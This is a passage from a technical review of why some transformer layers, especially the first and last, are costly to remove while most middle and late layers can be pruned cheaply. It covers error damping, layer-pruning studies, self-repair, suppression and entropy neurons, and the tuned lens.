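A layer damps the error if ρ is below 1 and amplifies it if ρ is above 1. Suppose the stream has a length of 10 and the error a length of 1, or 10 percent of the stream. If a layer lengthens the stream to 20 and the error to 1.5, the error falls to 7.5 percent of the stream and ρ is about 0.56. If the layer lengthens the stream only to 11, with the same error of 1.5, the error rises to 13.6 percent and ρ is about 1.86. The error gets longer in both cases, but in the first the stream grows by a larger factor than the error.

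To measure ρ, Basu and colleagues disturbed the embedding slightly and followed the error through the network. In layer 0 of GPT-2 Small, the error grew about 5.5-fold and the stream about 11-fold, so the error roughly halved as a share of the stream, which gives a ρ of 0.25. In layer 0 of Llama 2 7B, that share roughly tripled, which gives a ρ of 9.41. The last layer of GPT-2 Medium had a ρ of about 2 because its attention produced an unusually large output.

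Layer 0 is by far the most dangerous layer to disturb in GPT-2 Small, even though error propagation alone would make it the safest. The total effect of later layers on an error is the product of their ρ values. Every layer after layer 0 has a ρ below 1, so together they damp an error made in layer 0 more than an error made anywhere else.

A comparison of six models shows the same mismatch. The last column gives the largest share of layer 0's weights that Basu and colleagues could remove before perplexity rose by 100.

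| Model | Transitions between layers that damp errors | Largest ρ | Removable share of layer 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 11 of 11 | 0.96 | 50% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 21 of 23 | 2.05 | 50% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 13 of 23 | 1.11 | 60% |
| LFM2-2.6B (hybrid) | 19 of 29 | 1.12 | 80% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18 of 35 | 1.33 | 80% |
| Mistral 7B | 17 of 31 | 1.14 | 95% |

GPT-2 Small damps errors most consistently, yet its first layer tolerates the least compression. Wider models generally tolerate more, probably because they have more redundancy.

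Basu and colleagues suggest that errors made inside layer 0 are harmful because they arise after the strongest damping. But errors made in layers 1 to 11 also arise after it, and most of them do little harm. Their other suggestion is more specific to early layers. The output of the early feed-forward networks varies along only a few directions, and an error there may affect directions that later normalisation can't remove.

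The first layers may be the hardest to remove simply because removing them causes a very large error from the start. Basu and colleagues measured ρ with small disturbances, but skipping layer 0 of GPT-2 Small changes the stream by at least 91 percent of its length, which leaves later layers little of the normal signal. Damping may matter more for moderate errors in the middle of the network. Compressing the last layer of GPT-2 Small, which has no layers after it to damp the error, raised perplexity to 60, more than twice the level after compressing any of layers 6 to 10. The last layer may also be more important in itself, so this comparison only suggests that damping matters.

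### Which explanation fits which model?

This table compares the layers that start massive activations with the early layers whose removal does the most damage. All layers are numbered from 0, so the seventh layer is layer 6.

| Model | Costliest early layers | Layers that start the massive activation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0, and the feed-forward network of 1 | 0 |
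| Qwen2.5-7B | 1, for coherent text | 3 and 4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6, and the earliest layers on some tests | 6 |

Conversion of the embedding is the explanation that best fits layer 0 being critical, especially in GPT-2, where the damage drops sharply after the first layer. It would also fit the weaker role of early layers in tabular models with stronger input encoders, since those encoders do more of the conversion beforehand. In Llama 3 8B, the conversion and the massive activation both happen in layer 0, so skipping the whole layer can't separate their effects. The layer where the massive activation occurs may also differ between versions of the model, since Shi and colleagues place it at layer 6 in Llama 3.1 8B.

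Layer 1 of Llama 2 7B both joins word pieces and starts the massive activation, and either could explain why it is hard to remove. In Qwen2.5-7B, only the joining of word pieces happens early enough that it could make layer 1 critical. Layers 3 and 4 produce the massive activation together in that model, so removing only one of them may do limited harm.

Massive activations are the best explanation for why layer 6 of Qwen3-8B stood out in the experiments by Westerhoff and colleagues and by Song and colleagues. Other explanations fit less well because models with rotary position encoding, such as Qwen3, have usually done most of the joining of short words by then, and the embedding has already passed through six layers. However, the only evidence for massive activations here is that they appear at the same layer. A direct test would skip layer 6 at the first token only, then at every other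 token only, and compare the perplexity. If the massive activation matters most, skipping the layer at the first token should cause most of the increase in perplexity.

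## Why can most middle and later layers be removed at little cost?

Researchers have removed between a fifth and a half of the layers from several language models with little effect on multiple-choice scores, although the shortened models are often much worse at writing and calculation. Later layers can be removed partly because the residual stream grows in magnitude with depth, so each later layer changes it by a smaller fraction. The stream also carries information past a missing layer, and the remaining layers partly compensate for the loss.

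### Removing many layers at once

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed runs of consecutive layers from seven language models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. To choose a run, they compared the stream that enters it, x, with the stream that leaves it, y:

d = (1/π) × arccos( x·y / (|x| |y|) ).

This angular distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 0.5 if they are at right angles. The researchers deleted the run of layers with the smallest distance and joined the layers on either side. They then "healed" the model by fine-tuning it on at most 328 million tokens of web text, compared with the roughly 2 trillion tokens Meta had used to train Llama 2.

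Accuracy on the MMLU exam stayed nearly flat as more layers were removed, then dropped abruptly to the level of guessing. The drop came after removing 45 to 55 percent of the layers in the Llama 2 models, 35 percent in Mistral 7B, 25 percent in Phi-2 and 20 percent in the Qwen models. Llama 2 70B could therefore lose up to about 40 of its 80 layers before the drop.

Healing improved the exam scores only modestly but helped next-token prediction a lot. Without healing, the loss jumped to the level of guessing at about the same point where the exam scores fell to that level. The loss of the healed Llama 2 70B rose slowly and smoothly until at least 80 percent of the layers were gone, well past the point where its exam scores collapsed.

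A simpler rule, deleting the deepest layers except the last, worked almost as well after healing. Without healing, this rule quickly ruined the model. Gromov and colleagues conclude that healing corrects the mismatch at the cut and doesn't teach the model new knowledge. This is plausible because healing involves so little training.

*ShortGPT* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2024) scores each layer separately by its Block Influence, which is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the layer's input and its output. It then deletes the layers with the lowest scores, whether or not they are adjacent. Block Influence is nearly the same test as the angular distance for a single layer, but the two can disagree for several layers. If one layer turns the stream by 20 degrees and the next turns it back, each has a high Block Influence, but the pair has an angular distance of zero.

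Without any retraining, Men and colleagues removed 9 of the 32 layers of Llama 2 7B and 10 of the 40 layers of Llama 2 13B:

| Test | 7B intact | 7B shortened | 13B intact | 13B shortened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam, four choices) | 45.4 | 44.0 | 55.0 | 54.7 |
| HellaSwag (common sense, four choices) | 71.3 | 53.0 | 74.8 | 66.6 |
| XSum (writing summaries) | 19.4 | 0.7 | 23.5 | 17.6 |

The introduction to *ShortGPT* gives an MMLU score of 52.2 for the shortened 13B model. The headline result is that the 7B model kept 86 percent of its average score. This overstates how much ability the model kept, because the average includes tests on which the intact model did no better than chance, such as a two-choice test where it scored exactly 50 percent. In a compressed copy of the 7B model, removing nine layers left the MMLU score at 43 percent but raised perplexity from 8.0 to 40.8.

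### What the shortened models can't do

Men and colleagues suspected that writing suffers most because errors accumulate from token to token. To test a related idea, Gromov and colleagues had a shortened Llama 2 70B write out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions, and its accuracy again stayed fairly flat at first. But its accuracy on the mathematics problems in GSM8K and on HellaSwag, which requires no writing, fell as soon as they removed any layers. They conclude that the deeper layers matter more for reasoning than for stored knowledge.

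The MMLU comparison is weaker than it looks. The intact model scored only about 43 percent when it wrote out its reasoning, compared with 69 percent when it answered directly, so its score had much less room to fall. The result also differs from that of Song and colleagues, who found that removing middle and later layers did hurt performance on a written version of MMLU. Their models have fewer than half as many layers as Llama 2 70B, which may explain some of the difference.

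Shrestha and colleagues confirmed the losses in mathematics in models they had shortened by a quarter, and retraining only partly reversed them. Their test with one-token answers shows that accumulated errors can't be the whole cause. When a model loses a quarter of its layers with little apparent harm, it has usually kept its ability to pick an answer from a list.

### The stream outgrows each layer's update

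Suppose that the embedding has length 1 and that every layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to everything already in the stream. By Pythagoras' theorem, the stream entering layer l, counting from 1, has length √l. The first layer's update is therefore as long as its input and turns the stream by 45 degrees. The 32nd layer's update is only 1/√32, or about 0.18, times as long as its input and turns the stream by about 10 degrees.

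The same arithmetic applies to runs of layers. In this 32-layer model, the first eight layers together turn the stream by 71 degrees and the last eight by 30. A method that selects the run with the smallest angle would always select the deepest one, even though every layer writes a vector of the same length. A low score therefore partly reflects a layer's position.

Every update, early or late, has a length of about 0.17 of the final stream's, which is √33, so the stream's growth doesn't make late updates less important to the final prediction. But removing an early layer changes the next layer's input more. Without the first layer, the second layer's input lacks a component equal to 71 percent of its normal length, while the 32nd layer's input lacks only 18 percent without the 31st. Removing a late layer therefore keeps the input to the layers after it closer to normal, and fewer layers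 are affected.

Real updates vary in length and are not at right angles to each other. *ShortGPT* derives the same square-root growth for untrained pre-norm models, and Men and colleagues found that in trained models, too, a deep layer's output is very similar to its input. But *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) points out that a late layer can overwrite the stream by adding a vector about as long as the stream. Layer outputs do grow with depth in trained models, which offsets some of the dilution.

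### The curse of depth

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, argue that the growth of the stream also weakens later layers during training. A pre-norm layer divides its input by the standard deviation of the stream, σ, before using it. A small change in the stream therefore reaches the layer's function divided by σ, and the derivative of the whole layer is roughly

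I + (a matrix that shrinks as σ grows),

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. In a deep layer with a large σ, the second term is small and the layer passes changes in its input straight through. The paper's abstract states that the variance, σ², grows exponentially with depth, but its proof establishes only that growth lies between linear and exponential.

A layer whose derivative is close to the identity reacts weakly to its input, but it can still change that input a lot. For example, a layer that added the same long vector to every input would have exactly the identity as its derivative, and removing it could do great damage.

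Better evidence comes from two models of 130 million parameters that differ only in where they apply normalisation. In the pre-norm model, removing most layers after the first made almost no difference to accuracy on easy science questions. In the post-norm model, the early layers were dispensable and the deeper layers were critical. Sun, Song and colleagues found the same reversal in BERT-Large, an older post-norm model. The later layers of a deep transformer are therefore not always dispensable.

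The proposed remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, multiplies the normalised input of layer l by 1/√l, which slows the growth of the residual stream. In the 130-million-parameter model, it reduced the final layer's variance from about 175 to 25, and removing deep layers did more harm than it did without the scaling. Perplexity fell from 17.0 to 15.7 in a 1-billion-parameter model. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, the loss fell from 2.69 to 2.50.

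Kapl and colleagues didn't find the same benefit when they trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens. They compared LayerNorm Scaling with two ways of growing a model by copying middle layers. MIDAS copies an existing block of four layers, and LIDAS copies the four layers around the exact midpoint.

| Training method | Loss | Mathematical word problems | Synthetic reasoning tasks |
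|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.96 | 13.8% | 34.8% |
| LayerNorm Scaling | 1.97 | 11.0% | 44.4% |
| MIDAS | 1.97 | 16.1% | 40.9% |
| LIDAS | 1.96 | 18.6% | 47.3% |

To see how much the later layers contributed, the researchers trained a probe to extract a prediction from each layer. On one of the synthetic tasks, the ordinary model reached nearly its final accuracy by layer 18 of 24. The grown models kept improving up to the last layer, and skipping their late layers hurt performance more. The model with LayerNorm Scaling reached its best accuracy even earlier than the ordinary one, which is the opposite of the intended effect.

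The much longer training may explain why the two groups disagree about LayerNorm Scaling. Depth may matter too, since *LayerRoPE* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that LayerNorm Scaling gets worse beyond 96 layers. The results for grown models are better evidence about the cause of the curse, because these models also use pre-norm, yet their late layers contribute more. Pre-norm therefore can't be a sufficient explanation, and how the layers are trained also matters.

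### Routes around a missing layer

Veit and colleagues counted the paths through a residual network and found that deleting one block removes half of them, but a smaller share of the short ones. In a network of n blocks, deleting one leaves a fraction 1 − k/n of the paths that pass through k blocks. Nearly all of the training signal in their 54-block network came through paths of 5 to 17 blocks, of which 91 percent remain at length 5 and 69 percent at length 17.

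Deleting more blocks quickly reduces the number of intact paths. Of the paths that pass through 10 blocks, 81 percent remain after one block is deleted, but only about 10 percent after ten are. This fits the sharp rise in error that Veit and colleagues saw when they deleted several blocks together.

Gromov and colleagues explain why removing early layers does more damage than removing late ones, which the path count can't do. If the layers' outputs were independent, losing one term from their long sum would hardly matter. But each layer takes the sum so far as its input, so deleting an early layer changes nearly all the later outputs, while deleting a late one changes only a few.

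If many layers estimate the same thing, adding their outputs also averages out their errors. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) finds that the part of a language model's loss that depends on depth falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers, and attributes this to averaging. If the same rule held for removing layers from a trained model, going from 32 layers to 31 would raise that part of the loss by about 3 percent.

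Averaging only helps if the layers make different errors. Kamigaito, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity of Transformer Layers*, apply a standard identity to the layers' contributions to the logits:

squared error of the average = average squared error − diversity,

where diversity is the average squared distance of the contributions from their mean. Suppose that the right value is 10. Two layers that give 8 and 12 have an average squared error of 4 and a diversity of 4, so their average is exactly right. Two layers that both give 8 have the same average error but no diversity, and the second adds nothing. Kamigaito and colleagues conclude that an extra layer helps only if it behaves differently from the others, and that the gains shrink as layers accumulate.

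### Self-repair

When researchers remove part of a language model, later parts often change their output in a way that makes up some of the loss. To measure this self-repair, they compare two quantities. A component's direct effect is what its output adds to the logit of a token through the decoder, with all other components' outputs unchanged. The total effect of removing it is the change in that logit when the later layers run on the altered stream. Then

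self-repair = change in the logit − change in the direct effect.

For example, if a component directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport a player plays. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on a different prompt. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, changes in later layers restored about 70 percent of the loss in the leading token's logit. Typically, one later attention layer contributed more than usual, and late feed-forward networks that normally lower that logit lowered it less.

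Training with dropout had seemed a likely cause of such backup behaviour in GPT-2, but McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour in a model trained without dropout. Removing attention from the early layers, however, had a large total effect, even though that attention had almost no direct effect on the logit. It mattered because of what later layers did with its output, so those layers had little direct contribution to replace.

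In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied single attention heads on ordinary text and found self-repair in several model families. The repair was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes it overcompensated, so the prediction improved. They identified two mechanisms that don't require any component to detect damage.

The final normalisation is one mechanism that partly compensates for a missing head. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream vector, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the missing head contributed 0.5, and the other contributions grow by 2 percent. The logit becomes 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, a fall of 0.21 instead of 0.5. By a rough estimate, the normalisation makes up for about 30 percent of a head's direct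 effect on average.

The other mechanism is the loss of an opposing output. Suppose one component adds 2 to a logit and a later one subtracts 1.4 in response, for a net gain of 0.6. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.6 instead of 2. Rushing and Nanda traced much of this effect to a few neurons that differed from prompt to prompt.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) generalises this second mechanism. It argues that the opposition is already present at a fixed strength in the intact model and that deletion only releases it. The paper tests this account on four instruction-tuned models and a well-studied circuit in GPT-2 Small. If the account is right, much of what researchers call repair is ordinary behaviour that becomes visible only after a deletion.

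Rushing and Nanda also discuss the iterative inference hypothesis, which holds that each layer acts to improve the current prediction. Under this hypothesis, if an early head fails to do a task, the signal that the task is unfinished stays in the residual stream, and a later head with the same ability does it. In support of this, some heads contribute less when the researchers add each head's output to its own input, as if the task were already done. But later heads don't seem to take over in this way for heads that attend to the previous token or continue a repeated pattern.

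Balef and colleagues report self-repair outside language models, in tabular models. Kousar and Zia found that compensation in a hybrid image classifier depended on what the missing block had computed as well as on the size of the disturbance.

### Idle, duplicated or compensated for

Researchers call a layer redundant if removing it does little harm, which can happen for different reasons. The layer may contribute nothing useful even in the intact model. Another layer may do the same work, so the model needs only one of them. Or the layer may do work that no other layer normally does, but other layers compensate once it is removed.

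Skipping one layer can't distinguish these cases. For example, a model might answer correctly whenever an early layer A and a later layer B together give the right token a positive lead over its rival. If A is idle, it adds 0 to that lead and B adds 2. If the layers duplicate each other's work, each adds 2. If B compensates for A, A adds 2 and B adds 0, but B adds 2 when A is missing.

| Lead of the right token | A is idle | B duplicates A | B compensates for A |
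|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Remove A | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Remove A, but hold B's output at its normal value | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Remove B | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Remove A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing A alone gives the same result in all three cases. If the later layer compensates for A's removal, holding that layer's output at its normal value makes the answer fail, which doesn't happen in the other two cases. Removing B with and without A distinguishes an idle layer from a duplicated one. If A is idle, removing it makes no difference even when B is gone.

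*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows that removing heads one at a time can miss backup heads. GPT-2 Small has eight known backup heads, which copy a name into the output when three main heads are missing. Ranking heads by the damage from removing each one separated the backups from other heads with a ROC-AUC of 0.60, where chance is 0.50. Ranking them by how much their importance grew after the main heads were removed raised this to 0.94.

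The evidence suggests a mixture of explanations for whole layers. Few of the middle layers can be idle on every task, since removing them harms mathematics and writing. Exact duplication is also unlikely in most models, because copies of one layer are poor substitutes for its neighbours, though layers may still overlap in part of their work. Compensation is well documented for attention, but mostly in its effect on a single token's logit. The answer may also depend on the task. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) cites experiments on Llama and Qwen models in which changing the objective used to score layers changed which ones looked redundant.

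A layer might also be idle for some tokens and useful for others. Lawson and Aitchison (2025), in *Learning to Skip the Middle Layers of Transformers*, trained 12-layer models with a gate that could skip a span of middle layers for easier tokens. With the same estimated computation, these models predicted text no better than ordinary models with fewer layers. The gates may have been poorly trained, and the models were small, but the result doesn't suggest that middle layers are idle often enough to make skipping them worthwhile.

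## Why is the last layer of a language model often an exception?

The layers just before the last are among the cheapest to remove from a language model, yet in some models the last layer is among the costliest. Men and colleagues found this contrast in Llama 2 7B. It contradicted their own argument that the deepest layers should matter least because the residual stream outgrows their updates. To investigate, they removed the two halves of the last layer separately and measured perplexity on 100 passages from a collection of books:

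| Removed from Llama 2 7B | Perplexity | Rise in loss per token |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.60 | 0 |
| Attention of the last layer | 7.65 | 0.01 |
| Feed-forward network of the last layer | 12.35 | 0.49 |
| Whole last layer | 13.37 | 0.56 |

Nearly all of the damage comes from losing the feed-forward network. For comparison, Basu and colleagues found that layer 12 was the least harmful to skip of the layers they tested in this model. Skipping it raised perplexity by only 0.22, though they used different text.

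The last layer also changes the direction of the residual stream more than any other layer in Llama 2 7B and 13B, although deeper layers generally change it less, according to *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It* (2024). Gromov and colleagues likewise found some of the largest changes across runs of consecutive layers that include the last one.

One possible reason is that the last layer makes its own adjustments to the scores of particular tokens and to the model's confidence. Also, no later layer can repair the damage from removing it, and training fits the decoder only to the stream that the last layer produces.

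### Prediction and suppression neurons

A neuron in a feed-forward network is one entry of the vector between the network's two matrices. Each neuron has an output vector, w, which the network multiplies by the neuron's activation and adds to the residual stream. Multiplying the decoder matrix by w gives the neuron's approximate effect on the logit of every token. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) classified neurons by the distribution of these effects.

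Two statistics describe how a neuron's effects on the logits are distributed across tokens. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the effects after standardising them to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 3 for a normal distribution and much higher when a few tokens receive unusually large effects. Skew is the average third power of the same standardised effects, and its sign shows whether the large effects are mostly increases or decreases. If a neuron raises the logits of 100 tokens by 1 and leaves the other 9,900 unchanged, the kurtosis is about 98 and the skew about +9.8. If it lowers those 100 logits by 1 instead, the kurtosis is the same and the skew is about −9.8.

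Neurons with high kurtosis are prediction neurons if their skew is positive and suppression neurons if it is negative. One prediction neuron in GPT-2 Medium raises the logits of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. A suppression neuron in the same model lowers the logits of tokens that contain an opening parenthesis.

Gurnee and colleagues examined five versions of GPT-2 Medium, each trained from a different random starting point. In all five, prediction neurons became more common after the network's midpoint, and then suppression neurons increased sharply at the very end. The researchers found largely the same pattern in five Pythia models, which use separate matrices for the embedding and the decoder, so the pattern doesn't seem to depend on GPT-2's use of one matrix for both.

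Lad and colleagues applied the classification to 16 models. Prediction neurons were most common at about 85 percent of the depth, which is around layer 27 in a 32-layer model. They became rarer in the last tenth of the network, where suppression neurons outnumbered them. The output of the feed-forward networks also grew towards the end, and the logit lens prediction kept getting closer to the final prediction, in some models faster than in earlier layers. Lad and colleagues infer a separate stage, residual sharpening, in which the model already has plausible candidates for the next token and the final layers lower the scores of unlikely ones.

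However, suppression neurons also act on likely tokens. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that these neurons are active far more often when the next token belongs to the group they suppress. For example, a neuron that suppresses years tends to be active just before a year. Lad and colleagues got a similar result in GPT-2 XL when they trained probes to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". The best probes that used a single suppression neuron were about as accurate as the model itself.

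Gurnee and colleagues suggest that prediction and suppression neurons for the same tokens make partly independent errors, so combining them gives a better-calibrated estimate. If so, the final layers may correct excessive confidence in good candidates as well as eliminate bad ones, and "sharpening" describes only part of what they do.

Neither study removed the suppression neurons to see how much of the last layer's importance they explain. Swapping the last two layers made predictions very uncertain in some models, as would be expected if sharpening were lost. But removing the first layer has the same effect, so high uncertainty isn't specific evidence for sharpening.

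### Neurons that regulate confidence

Other neurons in the last layer, called entropy neurons or confidence neurons, have long output vectors but almost no direct effect on the relative scores of tokens. Training usually penalises large weights, so these neurons probably have some use. When Gurnee and colleagues fixed the activation of one in GPT-2 Medium at higher and higher values, the entropy of the output rose, while the rank of the correct token hardly changed.

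*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) explains how entropy neurons work. GPT-2 Small's residual stream is a vector of 768 numbers, and about a dozen directions in that space have almost no effect on the logits. Entropy neurons write almost entirely along these directions. This increases the vector's norm, so the final normalisation divides by a larger number and all the logits shrink together.

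For example, suppose the part of the stream that affects the logits has length 12 and the part that doesn't has length 9, so the whole vector has length 15. If entropy neurons lengthen the second part to 16, the whole vector has length 20, and normalisation leaves the first part a quarter smaller than before. Logits of 4, 2 and 0 become 3, 1.5 and 0. The probability of the leading token falls from 87 to 79 percent, but the order of the tokens stays the same.

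To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average, both with the normalisation free to adjust and with it held fixed. Holding it fixed made an insignificant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons but a large one for six entropy neurons, in some cases removing most of the effect on the loss. The researchers also found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

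Entropy neurons seem to protect the model against confident mistakes. When GPT-2 Small read a 100-token passage twice in a row, it became much more confident the second time. Limiting one of these neurons to its average activation from the first reading reduced the entropy of the model's predictions by up to 70 percent more. On ordinary text, the same neuron slightly raised the loss when the model was right but prevented very large losses when it was confidently wrong.

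Stolfo and colleagues also describe token frequency neurons, which move the output towards or away from the token frequencies in the training text. When a model has no strong prediction for the next token, its output can default to those frequencies.

An experiment on normalisation gives an idea of how much entropy neurons help a model. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) replaced the varying divisor in every normalisation step of GPT-2 with a constant, while fine-tuning the model. Replacing the activation of any of three entropy neurons in the last layer with its average raised the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium, but had no effect in the altered model. The altered model was overconfident, with an average entropy of 2.53 instead of 2.86. Yet its loss on held-out web text was only 0.025 higher than that of a model fine-tuned for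 just as long with normalisation intact.

That is less than a twentieth of the loss from removing Llama 2 7B's last layer. The comparison is rough, because the models are different and fine-tuning may have let other neurons take over some of the work, but it suggests that entropy neurons account for a small part of the last layer's value on typical text. They may matter more on unusual text. On the Pile, GPT-2 XL without normalisation had a median loss of 1.09, close to the original's 1.01, but its average loss was 130. Baroni and colleagues attribute the high average to extreme overconfidence on a few sequences.

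### No later layer to repair the damage

When a middle layer is missing, later layers can partly make up for it. After the last layer, only the final normalisation and the decoder remain. The normalisation can rescale the residual stream, but it can't replace a missing contribution to a particular token's score.

Removing the second-to-last layer usually does little damage, even though only one later layer is left to repair it. The lack of later layers to repair damage therefore can't be the main reason the last layer is important. If it were, the damage from removing a layer should rise gradually over the last several layers instead of jumping at the final one.

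Kim provides more direct evidence that the top state layer's importance depends on what uses its output, not on its being last in the stack. In the SPS design, no prediction layer reads that output, and zeroing the layer does no harm. In the Sequential design, every prediction layer reads it, and losing the layer does more harm than losing any other state layer except the first.

### The decoder's fit to the last layer

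Training adjusts the decoder to the last layer's output, not to the stream at any earlier depth. If the last layer is missing, the decoder receives a vector in a form it never received in training. If the layer before it is missing, the last layer still runs and can put the stream into roughly the right form. Men and colleagues therefore propose that the last feed-forward network is effectively part of the token classifier.

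Belrose and colleagues compared how the entries of the residual stream vary together at different depths. This pattern drifted gradually from layer to layer but often changed sharply at the final layer.

Kim trained a probe at each layer of a 12-layer transformer to identify the previous token. The probe's loss rose from 2.16 at layer 10 to 3.98 at layer 12, so the previous token had become much harder to identify. This is likely because attention in later layers may need information about the previous token, whereas the last layer's output goes only to the decoder. The last layers can therefore discard whatever the decoder doesn't need.

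### Separating missing information from the wrong form

Skipping the last layer is the same calculation as applying the logit lens to the stream that enters it. If h is that stream and W is the decoder, the logit lens computes

Norm(h)W.

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced, first translates the stream:

Norm(Ah + b)W.

Each layer has its own matrix A and vector b. The researchers trained them on about 66 million tokens to imitate the model's final output, without changing the model. This translation can rotate, stretch and shift the stream, but it can't bring in information from other positions or perform a nonlinear computation.

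Comparing the logit lens with the tuned lens divides the damage from skipping the last layer into two parts. Suppose the loss is 2.0 for the intact model, 2.6 for the logit lens and 2.1 for the tuned lens. Of the 0.6 increase, 0.5 comes from a mismatch in form that a simple translation can correct. The remaining 0.1 comes from information the last layer would have added or from a computation the translation can't perform.

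The results of Men and colleagues help narrow down that remainder for Llama 2 7B. Removing the last layer's attention, the only part of the layer that brings in information from other positions, did little harm. The feed-forward network can't add information about the text beyond what the vector at its position already contains. Most of the damage from removing this model's last layer must therefore come from losing a transformation of that vector, whether simple or complex.

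Belrose and colleagues found that the tuned lens had much lower perplexity than the logit lens across the models they tested, and that its predictions improved smoothly with depth. The residual stream therefore contains much of the final prediction well before the last layer.

In some models the logit lens fails badly. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction was often the token the model had just read. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the logit lens systematically favoured some tokens over others, even when the researchers ran the last layer before decoding. In most layers, its average predictions differed from the model's by a KL divergence of 4 to 5 bits. The tuned lens greatly reduced this bias. This suggests that the last layer can't always convert the stream from much earlier layers into a form that suits the decoder.

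The published graphs support the idea of a mismatch in form, but Belrose and colleagues don't report how much of the damage from losing the last layer the mismatch explains. In Pythia 6.9B there may be little to explain, since they found almost no damage when they skipped the last layer in their deletion test.

### Why some models need their last layer less

Other results besides those for Pythia 6.9B also count against a universal rule. In most of the question-answering experiments, the last layer was dispensable. Shrestha and colleagues found that even on mathematics and code, the layers whose removal did the most damage differed between Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B. But the choice of test doesn't explain every difference. In the experiments by Lad and colleagues, changes to the last layer generally caused large losses on HellaSwag and ARC-Easy too, which are both multiple-choice tests.

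GPT-2 tolerates swapping its last two layers, but the last layer still runs after the swap, so this doesn't show that the model can work without it.

Several differences between models could affect the importance of the last layer:

| Possible cause | Why it might matter | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Final normalisation | Neurons in the last layer use it to adjust confidence | Baroni and colleagues removed it from GPT-2 but did not test skipping the last layer |
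| Decoder weights shared with the embedding | The stream may stay closer to the form that suits the decoder | Gurnee and colleagues found suppression neurons with and without sharing, but did not remove or swap layers |
| Number of layers | In a deeper model, each layer may do a smaller share of the work | GPT-2 models with 12 to 48 layers all tolerate the swap |
| Dropout during training | It may encourage other parts of the network to duplicate the last layer's work | Lad and colleagues mention it only as a possible reason why the outputs of GPT-2's layers show smoother trends than those of Pythia's, and did not test it |
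| Attention and feed-forward network in parallel | In Pythia, the last feed-forward network can't use the last attention output | No direct test |

Garcia's two models have the same number of layers, yet the last layer can magnify small changes in its input about five times as much in Pythia 410M as in GPT-2 Medium. Depth can't explain that difference, but the models differ in all the other listed respects except the presence of a final normalisation. Separating these causes would require training models that differ in only one respect, and Lad and colleagues acknowledge that they did not isolate the causes.

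### What these models can show about vocabulary size

A large vocabulary could make the last layer more important by making a confident prediction harder. Suppose the right token's logit is higher than every other token's by the same amount, m. With V possible outputs, the probability of the right one is

1 / (1 + (V − 1)e^(−m)).

To reach 90 percent, m must equal ln(9(V − 1)):

| Possible outputs | Lead needed for 90 percent |
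|---|---|
| 2 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 4.4 |
| 50,257 (GPT-2) | 13.0 |
| 250,000 | 14.6 |

A language model therefore needs a much larger lead than a classifier with two classes, and suppression neurons could help create it. But a vocabulary five times as large as GPT-2's increases the lead needed by only 1.6. Nearly all language models have vocabularies in the tens or hundreds of thousands, so comparing them is a weak test of the effect of vocabulary size. GPT-2 and Pythia both have vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens but react differently to a swap of the last two layers, so a large vocabulary alone doesn't determine how the last layer behaves.

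The other explanations don't require a large vocabulary. Training fits the decoder to the last layer's output regardless of how many outputs the decoder has, and no model has a later layer that could compensate for removing the last one. With few outputs, it could even be easier for a model to adjust its confidence through directions that don't directly affect the logits. If the residual stream has 768 entries and the decoder has two outputs, at least 766 independent directions have no direct effect on the logits.

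According to *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders* (2024), the last layer may be essential when a shortened model generates text but not when it is used for something else, such as encoding text as a vector. The number of possible outputs (the vocabulary size) may contribute to this difference, but so may the token decoder's fit to the last layer. The comparison can't separate the two because a text encoder doesn't use the token decoder. A better test would keep a decoder trained on the last layer's output and change only the number of possible outputs.

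## Do models with only a few possible answers need their last layers?

Tabular foundation models fill in a missing column of a table, such as whether each loan applicant will default, by comparing new rows with rows whose answers are known. When classifying, most of these models choose among at most ten classes, while a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. If a last layer is critical because the model has to tell many outputs apart, the last layer of a tabular classifier should matter little.

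Most of the evidence supports this prediction. Removing the last layer of a tabular classifier usually has little effect on how well it ranks cases. However, the later layers still adjust its probabilities and change its answers in some difficult cases.

### Skipping, swapping and repeating

Balef and colleagues tested six tabular models on 49 two-class tasks and measured ROC-AUC. Each model's decoder has ten outputs, so a two-class task leaves eight unused.

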